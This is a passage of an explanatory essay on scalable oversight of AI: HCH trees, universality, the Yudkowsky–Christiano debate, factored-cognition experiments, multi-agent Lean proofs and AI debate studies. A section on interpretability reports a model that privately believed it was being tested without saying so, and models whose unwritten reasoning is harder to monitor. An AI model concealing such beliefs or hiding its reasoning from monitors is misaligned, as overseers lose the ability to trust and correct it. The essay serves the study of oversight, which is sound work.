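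The easiest case is a program that makes short deductions from general rules, such as the rules of poker and a rule that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. If the people in the tree can see the historical data, they can test these rules. Suppose they first give the rule about Bob a 1% chance of being true. If it is true, nine out of ten of Bob's twitches accompany a bluff, and if it is false, only half do. They then find ten past hands in which Bob twitched, and he was bluffing in all ten. This result is about 357 times as likely if the rule is true as if it is false, so by Bayes' theorem the rule's probability rises from 1% to about 78%. Once they trust the rules, they can follow the program's deductions and reach the same conclusions.

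A program that answers questions by simulating physics is a harder case. Christiano's extreme example is a program that simulates, atom by atom, a room containing two people, Alice and Bob. If the simulation is accurate, it seems reasonable to say that the program has beliefs about Alice and Bob, although it contains only the positions and movements of atoms. The tree can test the physics as it tested the rules about poker, but it must also find out which atoms make up Alice and what can be inferred about her from their movements. Christiano calls a guess about this a bridging hypothesis, and the tree would search for one that explains facts it already has about people. He hopes that this search isn't much harder than the one that found the program, since a program that answers questions about people must already contain part of the translation.

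Other programs might reason in ways that people don't. Christiano imagines one that forecasts the stock market by filling in a huge table of numbers. Each entry can be read as the probability that two statements are both true, and the program picks the table that maximises a mathematical quantity while obeying some rules of logic and probability. There is an argument for why this should work, but the tree may never find it, and a version that people could follow might be much longer than the program. The tree would have to notice that the forecasts are good, guess what the entries stand for, and learn to trust the rest of the table because the guess explains so much. Christiano describes this reasoning as "pretty speculative". He worries most about methods that succeed for no reason anyone can state, and less about an AI that designs another AI, because an overseer who knows what the first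 one knows also knows why it expects the second to work.

All this concerns an ideal tree. For practical use, Christiano suggested giving the overseer access to the AI under review. The overseer could, for instance, use tools for examining the AI's internal workings, or debaters that train together with the AI and can refer to items in its training data. He thought none of these was plausibly universal without some additional mechanism. Even in the ideal tree, some complicated inputs might confuse people or persuade them to behave badly, so they would have to work with a restricted range of inputs.

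### Whose trust counts

Restricting the inputs complicates the definition, because whether an overseer is universal depends on the observer. An observer who knows some fact will trust an overseer completely only if the overseer knows it too. Christiano says that a debate he judges himself might be universal from his point of view, but a debate judged by Alice couldn't be unless he believed that Alice knew everything he knew. This is often tolerable. For example, Google's engineers might conclude that their AI serves its users well, and users with different beliefs might disagree, as they can about any product.

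Someone who may only read short extracts can't use knowledge that depends on seeing more, such as an experienced programmer's sense that a whole design is wrong. From that programmer's usual point of view, a tree of people who read only extracts is not universal. We could judge the tree from the point of view of someone who knows less, but then we would have to show that this person knows enough. Christiano says we should be fairly happy to learn that someone who knew little chemistry would expect an AI to behave well, even though a chemist might foresee a disaster that this person would miss. He considers it a flaw that his definition of universality depends on an observer, and he hopes a better definition won't.

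Universality means only that the observer doesn't expect the AI to outwit the overseer. Christiano accepts that an AI might still sometimes do so by luck, for example by relying on an assumption that the overseer considers silly but turns out to be true.

### The Chinese room and its menu

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged the idea that a tree of well-meaning people would itself be well-meaning. His argument builds on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. A person who knows only English sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person uses the rulebook to work out which characters to send back. The replies are as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that following the right program isn't enough for understanding, because the person follows it perfectly and understands no Chinese.

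A common answer, the systems reply, is that the person is only one component, and that the whole system of person, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle responded that the person could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in their head, and would still not understand a word. Yudkowsky sides with the systems reply. A whole can have an ability that its parts lack, so the person's inability to understand Chinese doesn't show that the room can't.

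By the same reasoning, a whole can lack something that its parts have, such as good intentions. Suppose someone passes a menu into the room and asks, in Chinese, what it would like for dinner. The person inside may hate fish but can't stop the room from ordering it, because they don't know which characters mean "fish".

An HCH tree that understands only what its members understand can't oversee an AI that understands more. But if the tree understands more than its members do, their good intentions may not carry over to it, because people can apply their values only to what they understand. Christiano had described people who each live for one day and pass messages without anyone having an overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a name Christiano apparently found amusing and perhaps not inappropriate.

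Yudkowsky asks how such a group could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks. It uses information about how a function's slope changes, without writing out the Hessian, an enormous table of second derivatives. The members are bright, but they start out knowing only arithmetic, and each can learn at most algebra before their day ends. Someone who has never studied calculus can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation because he knows of no everyday comparison for it that is good enough to build with.

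The group might still succeed if its members carried out the steps of some larger program. Yudkowsky compares each of them to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. Even if the members were free to break the rules whenever they saw something wrong, they wouldn't know when to do it. Nobody who lacks the concept of Hessian-free optimisation can tell whether the group is using it for good or evil. Yudkowsky says that good people add up to a good system only under some further assumption, and that he doesn't know which one Christiano is making.

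Zhu gives a less exotic example of good intentions getting lost. An operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue, and one group of assistants proposes increasing the number of views as a subgoal. Another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, competently achieves this by counting every view three times. This doesn't help the operator, even though both groups were trying to.

### Christiano's replies

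Christiano agrees that good parts can make a bad whole, but denies that his argument assumes otherwise. He thinks a system turns against its makers not by accident but because something in it optimises for the wrong thing, as when a training process rewards behaviour that merely looks good. His plan is to start with weak assistants that contain no such optimisation, combine them to make them more capable without introducing any, and repeat. He admits that if well-meaning members did carry out a harmful optimisation between them, "we're back to square one".

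Christiano believes that people who each have only a short time will eventually reach good enough answers to the questions we face. When he and Yudkowsky discussed Hessian-free optimisation, Christiano suggested running an experiment. He expected groups to manage tasks that looked even harder to him, and he thought that he and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about how far people can divide up thinking. Researchers have tried to find out how far by running experiments with split tasks.

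Zhu supports this belief with a chain of assumptions about Fermat's last theorem. The first is that a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could perhaps prove it in 2,000 years, since people below that level made most of the progress in mathematics. The second is that someone with an IQ of 160 would need 100 years to do what the first person does in one, and that the same ratio holds from 160 to 140 and from 140 to 120. A person with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion.

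The assumptions are guesses, but even if they are right, the argument is about one person who remembers two billion years of work. In theory, a tree can easily supply that much work. Two billion years is about 70 trillion periods of 15 minutes, and a tree with ten subquestions per person reaches that size 14 levels below the top. But none of its members has more than 15 minutes of experience with the problem, so whatever the group learns has to be preserved in the messages.

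Zhu considers this difficulty too, asking how people who don't know calculus could design a rocket. He thinks weak HCH would struggle, but that strong HCH might manage by building up knowledge in its shared memory, with people acting as workers "much like ants in an ant colony", though he says he is still somewhat confused about the details. This answer eases the worry that the group couldn't do the task, but it nearly accepts Yudkowsky's picture of how the group would do it, since an ant doesn't understand the colony. Zhu also lists the problems that Christiano himself considers most important, including whether people can safely divide up every task without in effect building an AI "out of human transistors".

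Christiano has also proposed that the tree check its own work. Before an answer moves up, another tree looks for the best argument that the reasoning behind it has gone wrong in a dangerous way and decides whether that argument holds. The check is done three times, and the majority decides. Suppose one computation in a million goes wrong in this way, and each check is ten times as large and so goes wrong about once in 100,000 times. If the failures are independent, at least two of the three checks fail about three times in ten billion. But an input that misleads everyone who reads it may cause all three checks to fail, and repeating them doesn't help.

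Universality comes closest to the further assumption that Yudkowsky asked for. The members could use their values to judge a use of Hessian-free optimisation without understanding the technique if the tree's output included a true statement, in words they know, that the result would help someone break into hospitals. But this only works if the output includes everything relevant that the tree's combined work has uncovered. If the tree could use a technique without being able to provide its members with an explanation of what the technique was for, it would be like the room that orders fish. Nobody has proved that HCH is universal.

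### Ramanujan's continued fraction

Some critics doubt that groups can divide up the hardest thinking. On a podcast, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah illustrated this with the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. Given a very difficult problem, Ramanujan might see at once that the answer was a continued fraction, ask himself which one, and have the solution. This kind of insight doesn't seem to come from answering a list of subquestions.

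Harth replies in *Intuition* that flashes of insight are not a special way of thinking. When you catch a ball or see that 8 times 5 is 40, your brain also works unconsciously, and you are aware only of the result. We tend to talk about intuition when we can't explain a result afterwards. If a mathematician feels sure that a conjecture is true and finds a short proof two minutes later, they will cite the proof from then on, even though it wasn't what made them sure.

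Harth calls these hidden steps cognitive primitives, a term he credits to another writer. Everyone thinks by stringing them together, and Ramanujan's were just far more powerful than other people's. This makes Ramanujan less mysterious, but Harth recognises that it doesn't solve the problem for factored cognition. A group can't divide a primitive into smaller tasks, and people usually acquire new ones through talent and long experience. A popular estimate, which Harth doubts is literally true, is that mastering a field takes 10,000 hours. The 111,111 people in the tree work for nearly three times that long in total, but each gets at most 15 minutes of practice.

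One reader of Harth's essays objected to factored cognition on different grounds. This reader thinks understanding consists of countless small processes that run in parallel, mostly in the background, each becoming active when a situation is relevant to it. A programmer can rely on the rough rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac, because other processes will flag exceptions, such as file paths. In factored cognition, each contributor is like someone who presents a report at a meeting and leaves, and so can't correct what a later speaker gets wrong.

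The missing permission check fits this description well. The reviewer of part 15 would have objected if they had heard about part 4, but they were no longer involved by the time anyone could have told them.

Harth largely agrees with this objection, but he also argues that dividing up a problem is part of how anyone understands it. To multiply 12 by 17, most people work out 10 times 17 and 2 times 17 and add the results. When they choose a present, they ask what their friend enjoys or has complained about lately. A person who thinks about one problem for a hundred years also asks and answers subquestions, so HCH can't be bound to fail merely because it does the same.

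Someone who thinks alone can make more progress than the person at the top of the tree because they can ask many more questions, each building on earlier answers. Harth suggests that the better you understand a problem, the more you gain from each subquestion, because you ask better ones. In his simple model, each answer adds a fraction *c* to the progress so far, so progress after *t* questions is (1 + *c*)<sup>*t*</sup>. If the person at the top gets excellent answers that each add 50%, their progress grows about 58-fold after ten questions. Someone who thinks alone may gain only 1% from each question, but after 1,000 questions their progress has grown about 21,000-fold. The person at the top could ask the tree which questions to ask, but Harth thinks finding the best questions is about as hard as solving the problem.

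The model is only a sketch, and nobody has measured *c*, but it shows where HCH might fail even if every copy answered every question perfectly. Information in the tree also has to pass through written messages, so a person who discovers that a side issue matters more than their own question may leave it out of the reply. Harth concludes that an HCH tree would not be superintelligent. He is more hopeful about debate, because the debaters already understand the problem and can choose the best way to divide it.

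### Reading what the AI doesn't write

Much of this depends on how much an overseer can find out about the AI's reasoning. When Christiano wrote about universality, he left open whether interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, would be good enough to reveal it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. An overseer who reads only what the model writes will therefore miss more of what it knows, so the need for interpretability has grown.

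*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool that does something close to what Christiano's bridging hypotheses were supposed to do. A language model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers. The tool trains one AI to describe that list in ordinary text and a second AI to rebuild the list from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt list is to the original, the more information the text must have contained. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

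The training rewards the two AIs for rebuilding the numbers and does not directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand, so a description could in principle let the second AI rebuild the numbers perfectly and still mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with other methods. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

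Anthropic's team has also moved away from its long-standing goal of fully explaining neural networks. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about detailed explanations. They found that individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, are predictable and that people can describe them concisely.

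Even an accurate translation would give the overseers a great deal to read. Suppose an AI writes the 40,000-line program about one word at a time, with ten words to a line, and a tool describes the AI's internal state in 100 words at each step. The descriptions would total 40 million words. At a normal reading speed of 250 words a minute, about 10,700 people with 15 minutes each could read them all, and the tree has ten times as many people. But some flaws, like the missing permission check, may show only when someone reads two descriptions together, and those two will probably go to different readers.

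## What happened when people and models split up hard problems?

Christiano wanted to settle part of his disagreement with Yudkowsky by experiment. Nobody has built anything close to an HCH tree, but since 2018 researchers have divided programming puzzles, arguments about film reviews, whole novels and a famous mathematical proof among people or AIs who each handled a small part. The work from before 2025 is dated because it relied on volunteers or on language models far weaker than today's, but it is still useful because many of the failures came from how the researchers divided the work.

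### Ten minutes each

Between September and November 2018, Ought had programmers work in relay to solve puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require some mathematical insight and a working program. A simple one asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes, and a code editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over the notes and code. The relay ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

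The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. On 25 of the problems, the chain grew to more than five people. They spent 48 hours in total. The organisers estimated that one person working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, which comes to between 13 and 60 hours for all 40.

Players made the most progress when the previous person had left a clear next step that they could take without understanding the whole problem. On one puzzle about prime numbers, the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a player could write that test in ten minutes without knowing what it was for. On other problems, a player opened ten pages of notes on earlier attempts, with no obvious next step, and sometimes spent the whole turn reading. To remedy this, players labelled notes or crossed them out to show newcomers what to skip, and a few gave up their turns to tidy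 the document.

In the longest chain, 41 players worked on the same problem, which was to count the numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. Their program recorded which digits each number contained, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as absent. The mistake was still there when the last player finished. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the code, and ten minutes was too short for that. Tidy notes would not have solved this. Nor could anyone hand the search to the next player as a self-contained task, because nobody knew which line to suspect.

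The organiser drew no firm conclusion from these results. The players were new to working this way, and 48 hours spread over 40 problems allowed only about seven turns per problem. Nobody ran a careful comparison with people working alone. The groups might have failed because of the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software. Unlike in HCH, every player in the relay could read the original problem if they had time.

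The website checked only the final number, so the relay measured whether a chain could reach a correct answer. Nobody asked the players further questions about the programs they had built. But each handover informally tested whether notes could pass on understanding in ten minutes, and often the notes could not.

### One step of an argument

Ought's next experiments divided the work into a tree. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together tell true claims from false ones. The experiments used no machine learning. Owain Evans, a member of the team, said the aim was to learn whether iterated amplification and debate could work.

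An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive view of relations between men and women. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using a few supporting points, each with a few quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations to undermine the argument. Some judges saw the main claim and the supporting points, and estimated how likely the claim was if the points were true. Others saw a single point with its quotations. No judge read the review. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

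The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, and 2,722 judgements. People who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the group accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. So 69% of its verdicts were correct, compared with 51% if it had rejected every claim. For safety, the encouraging result is that the group accepted so few false claims.

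However, the result is fragile. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the researchers needed a rule for combining their estimates, which they picked after seeing the data. Under another plausible rule, accuracy fell to 59%. The experiment also did not show that deeper trees work better. Single-step arguments reached 65%, which is too close to 69% to distinguish with so few claims. The case for HCH depends on the gains continuing as the tree grows.

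Judges had particular trouble noticing what an argument lacked. One false claim was that a film reviewer was glad the film's political message had reached the world despite a ban in China. The supporting points were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. Together they seem to prove the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed this gap, and the opposing expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations and no sentence in the review mentions what the argument leaves out. Ought examined nine false claims that had got through under a looser rule and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them. The 20 code reviewers faced the same difficulty, since a missing permission check leaves no suspicious line to read.

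True claims, by contrast, failed because their evidence was spread across a passage. One film review has a paragraph about a decent woman who puts up with a racist at work, a traffic jam and a stranger who spoils the ending of her book. The paragraph makes the film sound good, but no single sentence does, so an expert who wants to show that the reviewer liked the film has nothing short to quote. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases, and hoped eventually to judge claims about whole collections of books.

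This experiment measured verdicts, and although the judges explained each estimate in writing, nobody put the explanations together or asked the group anything else about the review. By September 2022, Ought had turned to language models and released a library for writing programs that combine many small calls to them.

### Summaries of summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) applied the idea to novels. The researchers used GPT-3, a language model that could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised them one by one. It then summarised those summaries in groups of ten to thirteen, and repeated the process until it had one summary of the whole book. For context, the researchers also showed the model its own summaries of earlier passages.

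People trained the model by writing sample summaries and by choosing the better of two that the model had written. They compared each summary only with the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text was a string of summaries, so they could supervise the work without reading the book. Reading and summarising a book took a person over 13 hours, more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

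For the final test, the researchers did use people who had read the books. Two people read and summarised each of 40 popular books published in 2020, then rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries scored no higher, but the model's were much worse on average.

The whole-book summaries also scored much lower than the separate steps. A summary can be faithful to the text it was made from and still be wrong about the book if that text contained a mistake. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that built up from level to level, and note that raters might have caught some of them if they could have consulted the original.

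Other losses came from the division itself. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and described it as a marriage proposal. A clue in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter, and by then it has been dropped from the summary of the early chapters. Love or resentment may build up through details that are each too small to include in a chapter summary. The finished summaries tended to read like lists of events. The best-rated model summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* begins with the 2008 election victory and leaves out the childhood, marriage and early career that take up most of the best human summary.

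Wu and colleagues also tested whether a second AI could use the summaries to answer new questions about books and film scripts without seeing the originals. Its answers scored 21 out of 100 for how closely their wording matched reference answers. Another system that could look up passages in the originals scored 32. When the second AI had only the final summary, and not the longer set of summaries one level down, its score fell to about 18, so the last step had discarded some useful information.

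This is a weak test of what the pipeline could answer. A larger question-answering model did considerably better with the same summaries, so the summaries didn't cause some of the failures. The questions also came from people who had read Wikipedia's plot summaries, so they were mostly about things a summary would mention. A question about a faint clue in chapter two would have been much harder. Even so, the comparison suggests that a pipeline should keep the original material available after it has produced its verdict.

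### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

By 2026, teams of AI agents were completing far larger projects. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes one from February. In two weeks and with little supervision, the agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and cost about $20,000 to produce.

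In August, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. In 1995, Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof that only specialists could follow. The agents had to rewrite it in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in which a computer checks every step. They could leave nothing to the reader, and they had to prove results that Wiles could simply cite.

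One researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed the project. According to Anthropic, the mathematical guidance consisted of occasional instructions, such as to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. People wrote only one line of the Lean code, the statement of the goal. After 11 days, the agents had a proof of 13 million lines, built from about 29,500 smaller theorems.

Their early attempts had failed much as the relay had. The agents made a promising start, then lost track of one another's work and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, adds that they duplicated work. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and colleagues at Columbia had designed. Prove2Me keeps a graph of every statement that needs a proof, linked to the smaller statements it depends on. An agent could look up which statements were ready to work on,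 choose one, and ignore nearly everything else. This gave the agents thousands of clear, self-contained next steps, whereas getting even one in the relay had been a matter of luck.

### Why the pieces fitted together

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, show how the division works with a smaller theorem, about cubes with any number of dimensions. A nine-dimensional cube has 512 corners. Choose any 257 of them, one more than half. The theorem states that at least one chosen corner has three or more chosen neighbours. (In n dimensions the number is √n.)

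The proof starts from a 512-by-512 table with a row and a column for each corner. An entry is 1 or −1 if the two corners are neighbours and 0 if they are not. Any such symmetric table has a list of characteristic numbers called eigenvalues, and the proof rests mainly on three statements about them:

- With a suitable choice of signs, the table has the eigenvalue 3 exactly 256 times and the eigenvalue −3 exactly 256 times.
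- If you keep only 257 of the rows and the matching columns, the largest eigenvalue of the smaller table is at least the 256th largest of the full table.
- Some chosen corner has at least as many chosen neighbours as the largest eigenvalue of the smaller table.

The 256th largest eigenvalue of the full table is 3, so the smaller table has an eigenvalue of at least 3, and some corner has at least three neighbours. An agent can submit this short argument before anybody has proved the three statements. Lean confirms that the theorem follows from them, and each one becomes a separate task. The agent who takes the second statement needs to know about tables of numbers but not about cubes. Once a statement is on the platform, nobody can edit it, and Lean accepts a proof only if it proves exactly that statement. When all three have been proved, the theorem is proved too, so nobody has to recombine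 the results by hand, which is the step that went wrong in the book summaries.

This is possible because each statement includes everything that one part may assume about another. The 20 code reviewers had no such statements. Part 4 of their program was safe only if the code that called it had checked for permission, but that condition existed only in the intentions of the AI that wrote the program. In Lean, the condition would have been part of the statement about part 4, and nobody could have used that statement to prove the whole program safe without also proving that part 15 met the condition.

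An exact statement may still be false. In the project on cubes, one agent proposed a statement that overlooked a boundary case, another agent disproved it, and the first supplied a corrected version. In the Fermat project, agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma that passed one such review on the last morning. A second agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. If both agents had missed the error, the project would have lost time, but the lemma could not have led to a false theorem, because Lean would not have accepted a proof of it.

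The remaining danger, which Lean can't detect, is that a true statement may not mean what people intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the statements an AI had proved were faithful to the original mathematics. Prove2Me therefore has people check the main goal, its definitions and a few milestones, and leaves the thousands of statements in between to the agents. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the main statement is one line long, and a separate program confirmed that it matched a reference version. Nobody knows how to write a comparable statement for "this AI is safe to deploy".

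The agents also had a good plan to follow, a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor that already broke the proof into its major theorems. The agents made thousands of smaller divisions themselves, but people who understood the whole proof had made the largest ones. Relay players, by contrast, had ten minutes to work out how to divide the problem as well as solve it.

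### A thousand agents without a director

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports a second run without Prove2Me or directions from a researcher. One agent led and 999 helped. They shared code through Git, a standard programming tool, and used an ordinary database to claim tasks and leave notes. They finished in 28.7 hours, generated a third as much text as the first team, and produced a proof one seventh as long.

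This shows that the agents can organise themselves with general tools, provided that Lean still checks every piece. But Anthropic gave them a head start: the final theorem, 59 milestones, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. They also used a newer model. Martin calls the run a toy experiment, and we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from the model, the head start or the larger team.

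Chen and colleagues also can't tell whether their improvement over an earlier project came more from a better way of dividing the work or from newer models. Six agents on Prove2Me turned a textbook into 151,000 lines of Lean in 13 days, on subscriptions costing about $400. The earlier project, by another group, had used 30,000 agents and about $100,000 to produce 130,000 lines from a different textbook. To separate the two effects, somebody would have to keep the model the same and change only how the agents work together, which Chen and colleagues leave for later.

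### Questions for the Fermat team

The Fermat project established beyond reasonable doubt that its verdict was correct, which is one of the three things a pipeline can provide. Prove2Me checks each theorem separately, so the team afterwards recompiled all 29,511 of them and built the whole proof as a single project. Two independent checking programs accepted it. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise a more modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, also compiled and checked it.

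Nobody systematically tested whether the agents could answer new questions about what they had made, though one episode comes close. On the sixth day, a reviewer remarked that part of the proof didn't use the argument of Mazur's that people usually cite. An agent reread the finished statements, worked out which steps they followed, and concluded that the steps came from Mazur's 1977 paper, not his better-known 1978 one. A pipeline with the second achievement should be able to answer this sort of question. But the reviewer had already supplied much of the answer, and Anthropic has not independently verified the mathematics in the agents' recorded reasoning.

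When the team later moved the proof to a newer version of Lean, 5,672 of the proof files, or 19%, needed individual repairs. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude described the proof as fragile and impossible to read as mathematics. The agents had proved each theorem in isolation, so about two in five of the theorem statements in the files repeat one from another file word for word, and more than 300 files contain the same basic lemma. A mathematician with a view of the whole proof would have proved that lemma once. Isolation let dozens of agents work at the same time, but it also left nobody responsible for noticing what their parts had in common.

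Some people already understood the proof before the project began. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard writes that we learn essentially nothing new mathematically from the agents' work, because it faithfully follows an argument that number theorists already accept. Buzzard values it as evidence that computers will soon be able to check new research as it appears. The project at Imperial had also promised a document that would let people explore the modern proof, and Buzzard still intends to make it.

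## Does a debate teach the judge anything beyond who won?

The agents that wrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem worked with Lean, a proof checker that rejected every faulty step. Most questions have no such checker. In a debate, a second AI looks for faults instead, and a judge decides whether it has found one. Since 2022, researchers have often tested how well judges pick the right answer after a debate, but rarely what else the judges learned.

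### Alaska or Bali

In the game that Irving and colleagues propose, each debater states an answer, and then the two take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The game is zero-sum, so neither debater has a reason to leave the other's weak arguments unchallenged.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a person who asks where to go on holiday. The first debater says Alaska, and the second says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. If the first debater had switched to Hawaii halfway through, it should have lost, because Bali was a good enough counter to Alaska.

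In a debate over whether to holiday in Bali or Alaska, the judge hears about passports but not about Bali's beaches or Alaska's weather. This is deliberate, because long arguments usually cover many separate points, and a debate can be short by following only the one in dispute. But a friend who talked the judge through all the considerations would leave them better able to choose their next holiday than the debate would.

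### A hundred halvings

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory they need, gives an idea of how far short debates can reach. Suppose the judge is a computer program that must finish in a reasonable time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, it can settle the problems in a class called P. If an AI supplies a solution x, the judge only has to check it, which covers the class NP. If an opponent may then reply with y, the judge can settle whether some x survives every possible reply:

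∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

Here q is the question and H is the judge's procedure, which returns 1 if it accepts x. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, these formulas can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

The reason is similar to the one in the debate about primes. A computer with 100 bits of memory has 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, so it may run for about 10<sup>30</sup> steps before it finishes. The first debater claims to know what state it finishes in and what state it was in halfway. The opponent disputes one half of the run, and they keep halving the disputed part in the same way. After 100 halvings, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check by comparing two short strings of bits.

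The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never makes mistakes. Irving and colleagues treat it as an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### One well in a thousand

A smaller example shows what the judge learns. Suppose a country has ten regions, each with ten towns, and each town has ten wells. The question is how many of the 1,000 wells are contaminated. The first debater answers 137 and gives a figure for each region. The opponent disputes one region's figure, so the first debater gives figures for its ten towns. The opponent disputes one of those, so the first debater says which of that town's wells are contaminated. The opponent disputes one well, and the judge tests its water.

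The judge has added up ten numbers three times and tested a single well. If the total were false, the figure for at least one region would be false, as would the figure for at least one of its towns and the entry for at least one well there. A capable opponent would have led the judge to such a well. So if the test supports the first debater, the judge can believe the total without seeing the other 999 wells. Without an opponent, a judge who tested wells at random would have to test 950 of them to have a 95% chance of finding the false entry if there were only one.

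The judge learns more than the total. The first debater has made 31 statements: the total, ten figures for regions, ten for towns and ten entries for wells. The opponent could have won by attacking any false one, so the judge can trust them all. The judge knows which region has the most contaminated wells, but not which town does, having heard figures for only ten of the 100 towns. The judge cannot say why any well is contaminated, or what would happen if a factory closed. The judge also learns nothing from which region the opponent chose to hear about in detail, because if the first debater told the truth, the opponent had no false figure to attack and might as well have picked a region at random.

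In some debates, the judge may not know what the words mean. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. After many exchanges, the debaters agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree only about whether the free functor is therefore unique. A judge with basic mathematical training can see that it is, without knowing what a functor is. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy. They left two questions for experiments, whether people can judge such steps reliably and whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

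### Stories that the judge could not read

In the first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate", two AI debaters saw a handwritten digit, each claimed it was a different digit, and they took turns revealing single pixels to an AI judge. When the judge saw six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the pictures.

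Early tests with people were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't help judges who had only a short time to look at the text. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments by professional writers. Sixteen judges had up to five minutes for each judgement, could look at the text, and could decline to answer. They were right 74.8% of the time with only short extracts to guide them and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference too small to be meaningful.

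*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debates about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. The 19 participants were mostly student debaters at New York University. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. When consultants did so, they fooled the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, accuracy was about the same in debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 was poor at finding useful quotations and at arguing for a false answer.

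On average, a debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. Michael and colleagues count this in the method's favour, because nobody could read all the material behind a hard scientific question. But it also means that most judges probably couldn't have retold the plot. The scoring encouraged judges to stop as soon as another round seemed unlikely to help, because a judge who gave the right answer a probability p scored log<sub>2</sub> p, less 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who gave the two answers even odds at the start would score −1. The average was −0.89 for human debates and −1.24 for human consultancies, so judges of consultancies scored worse on average than they would have with even odds.

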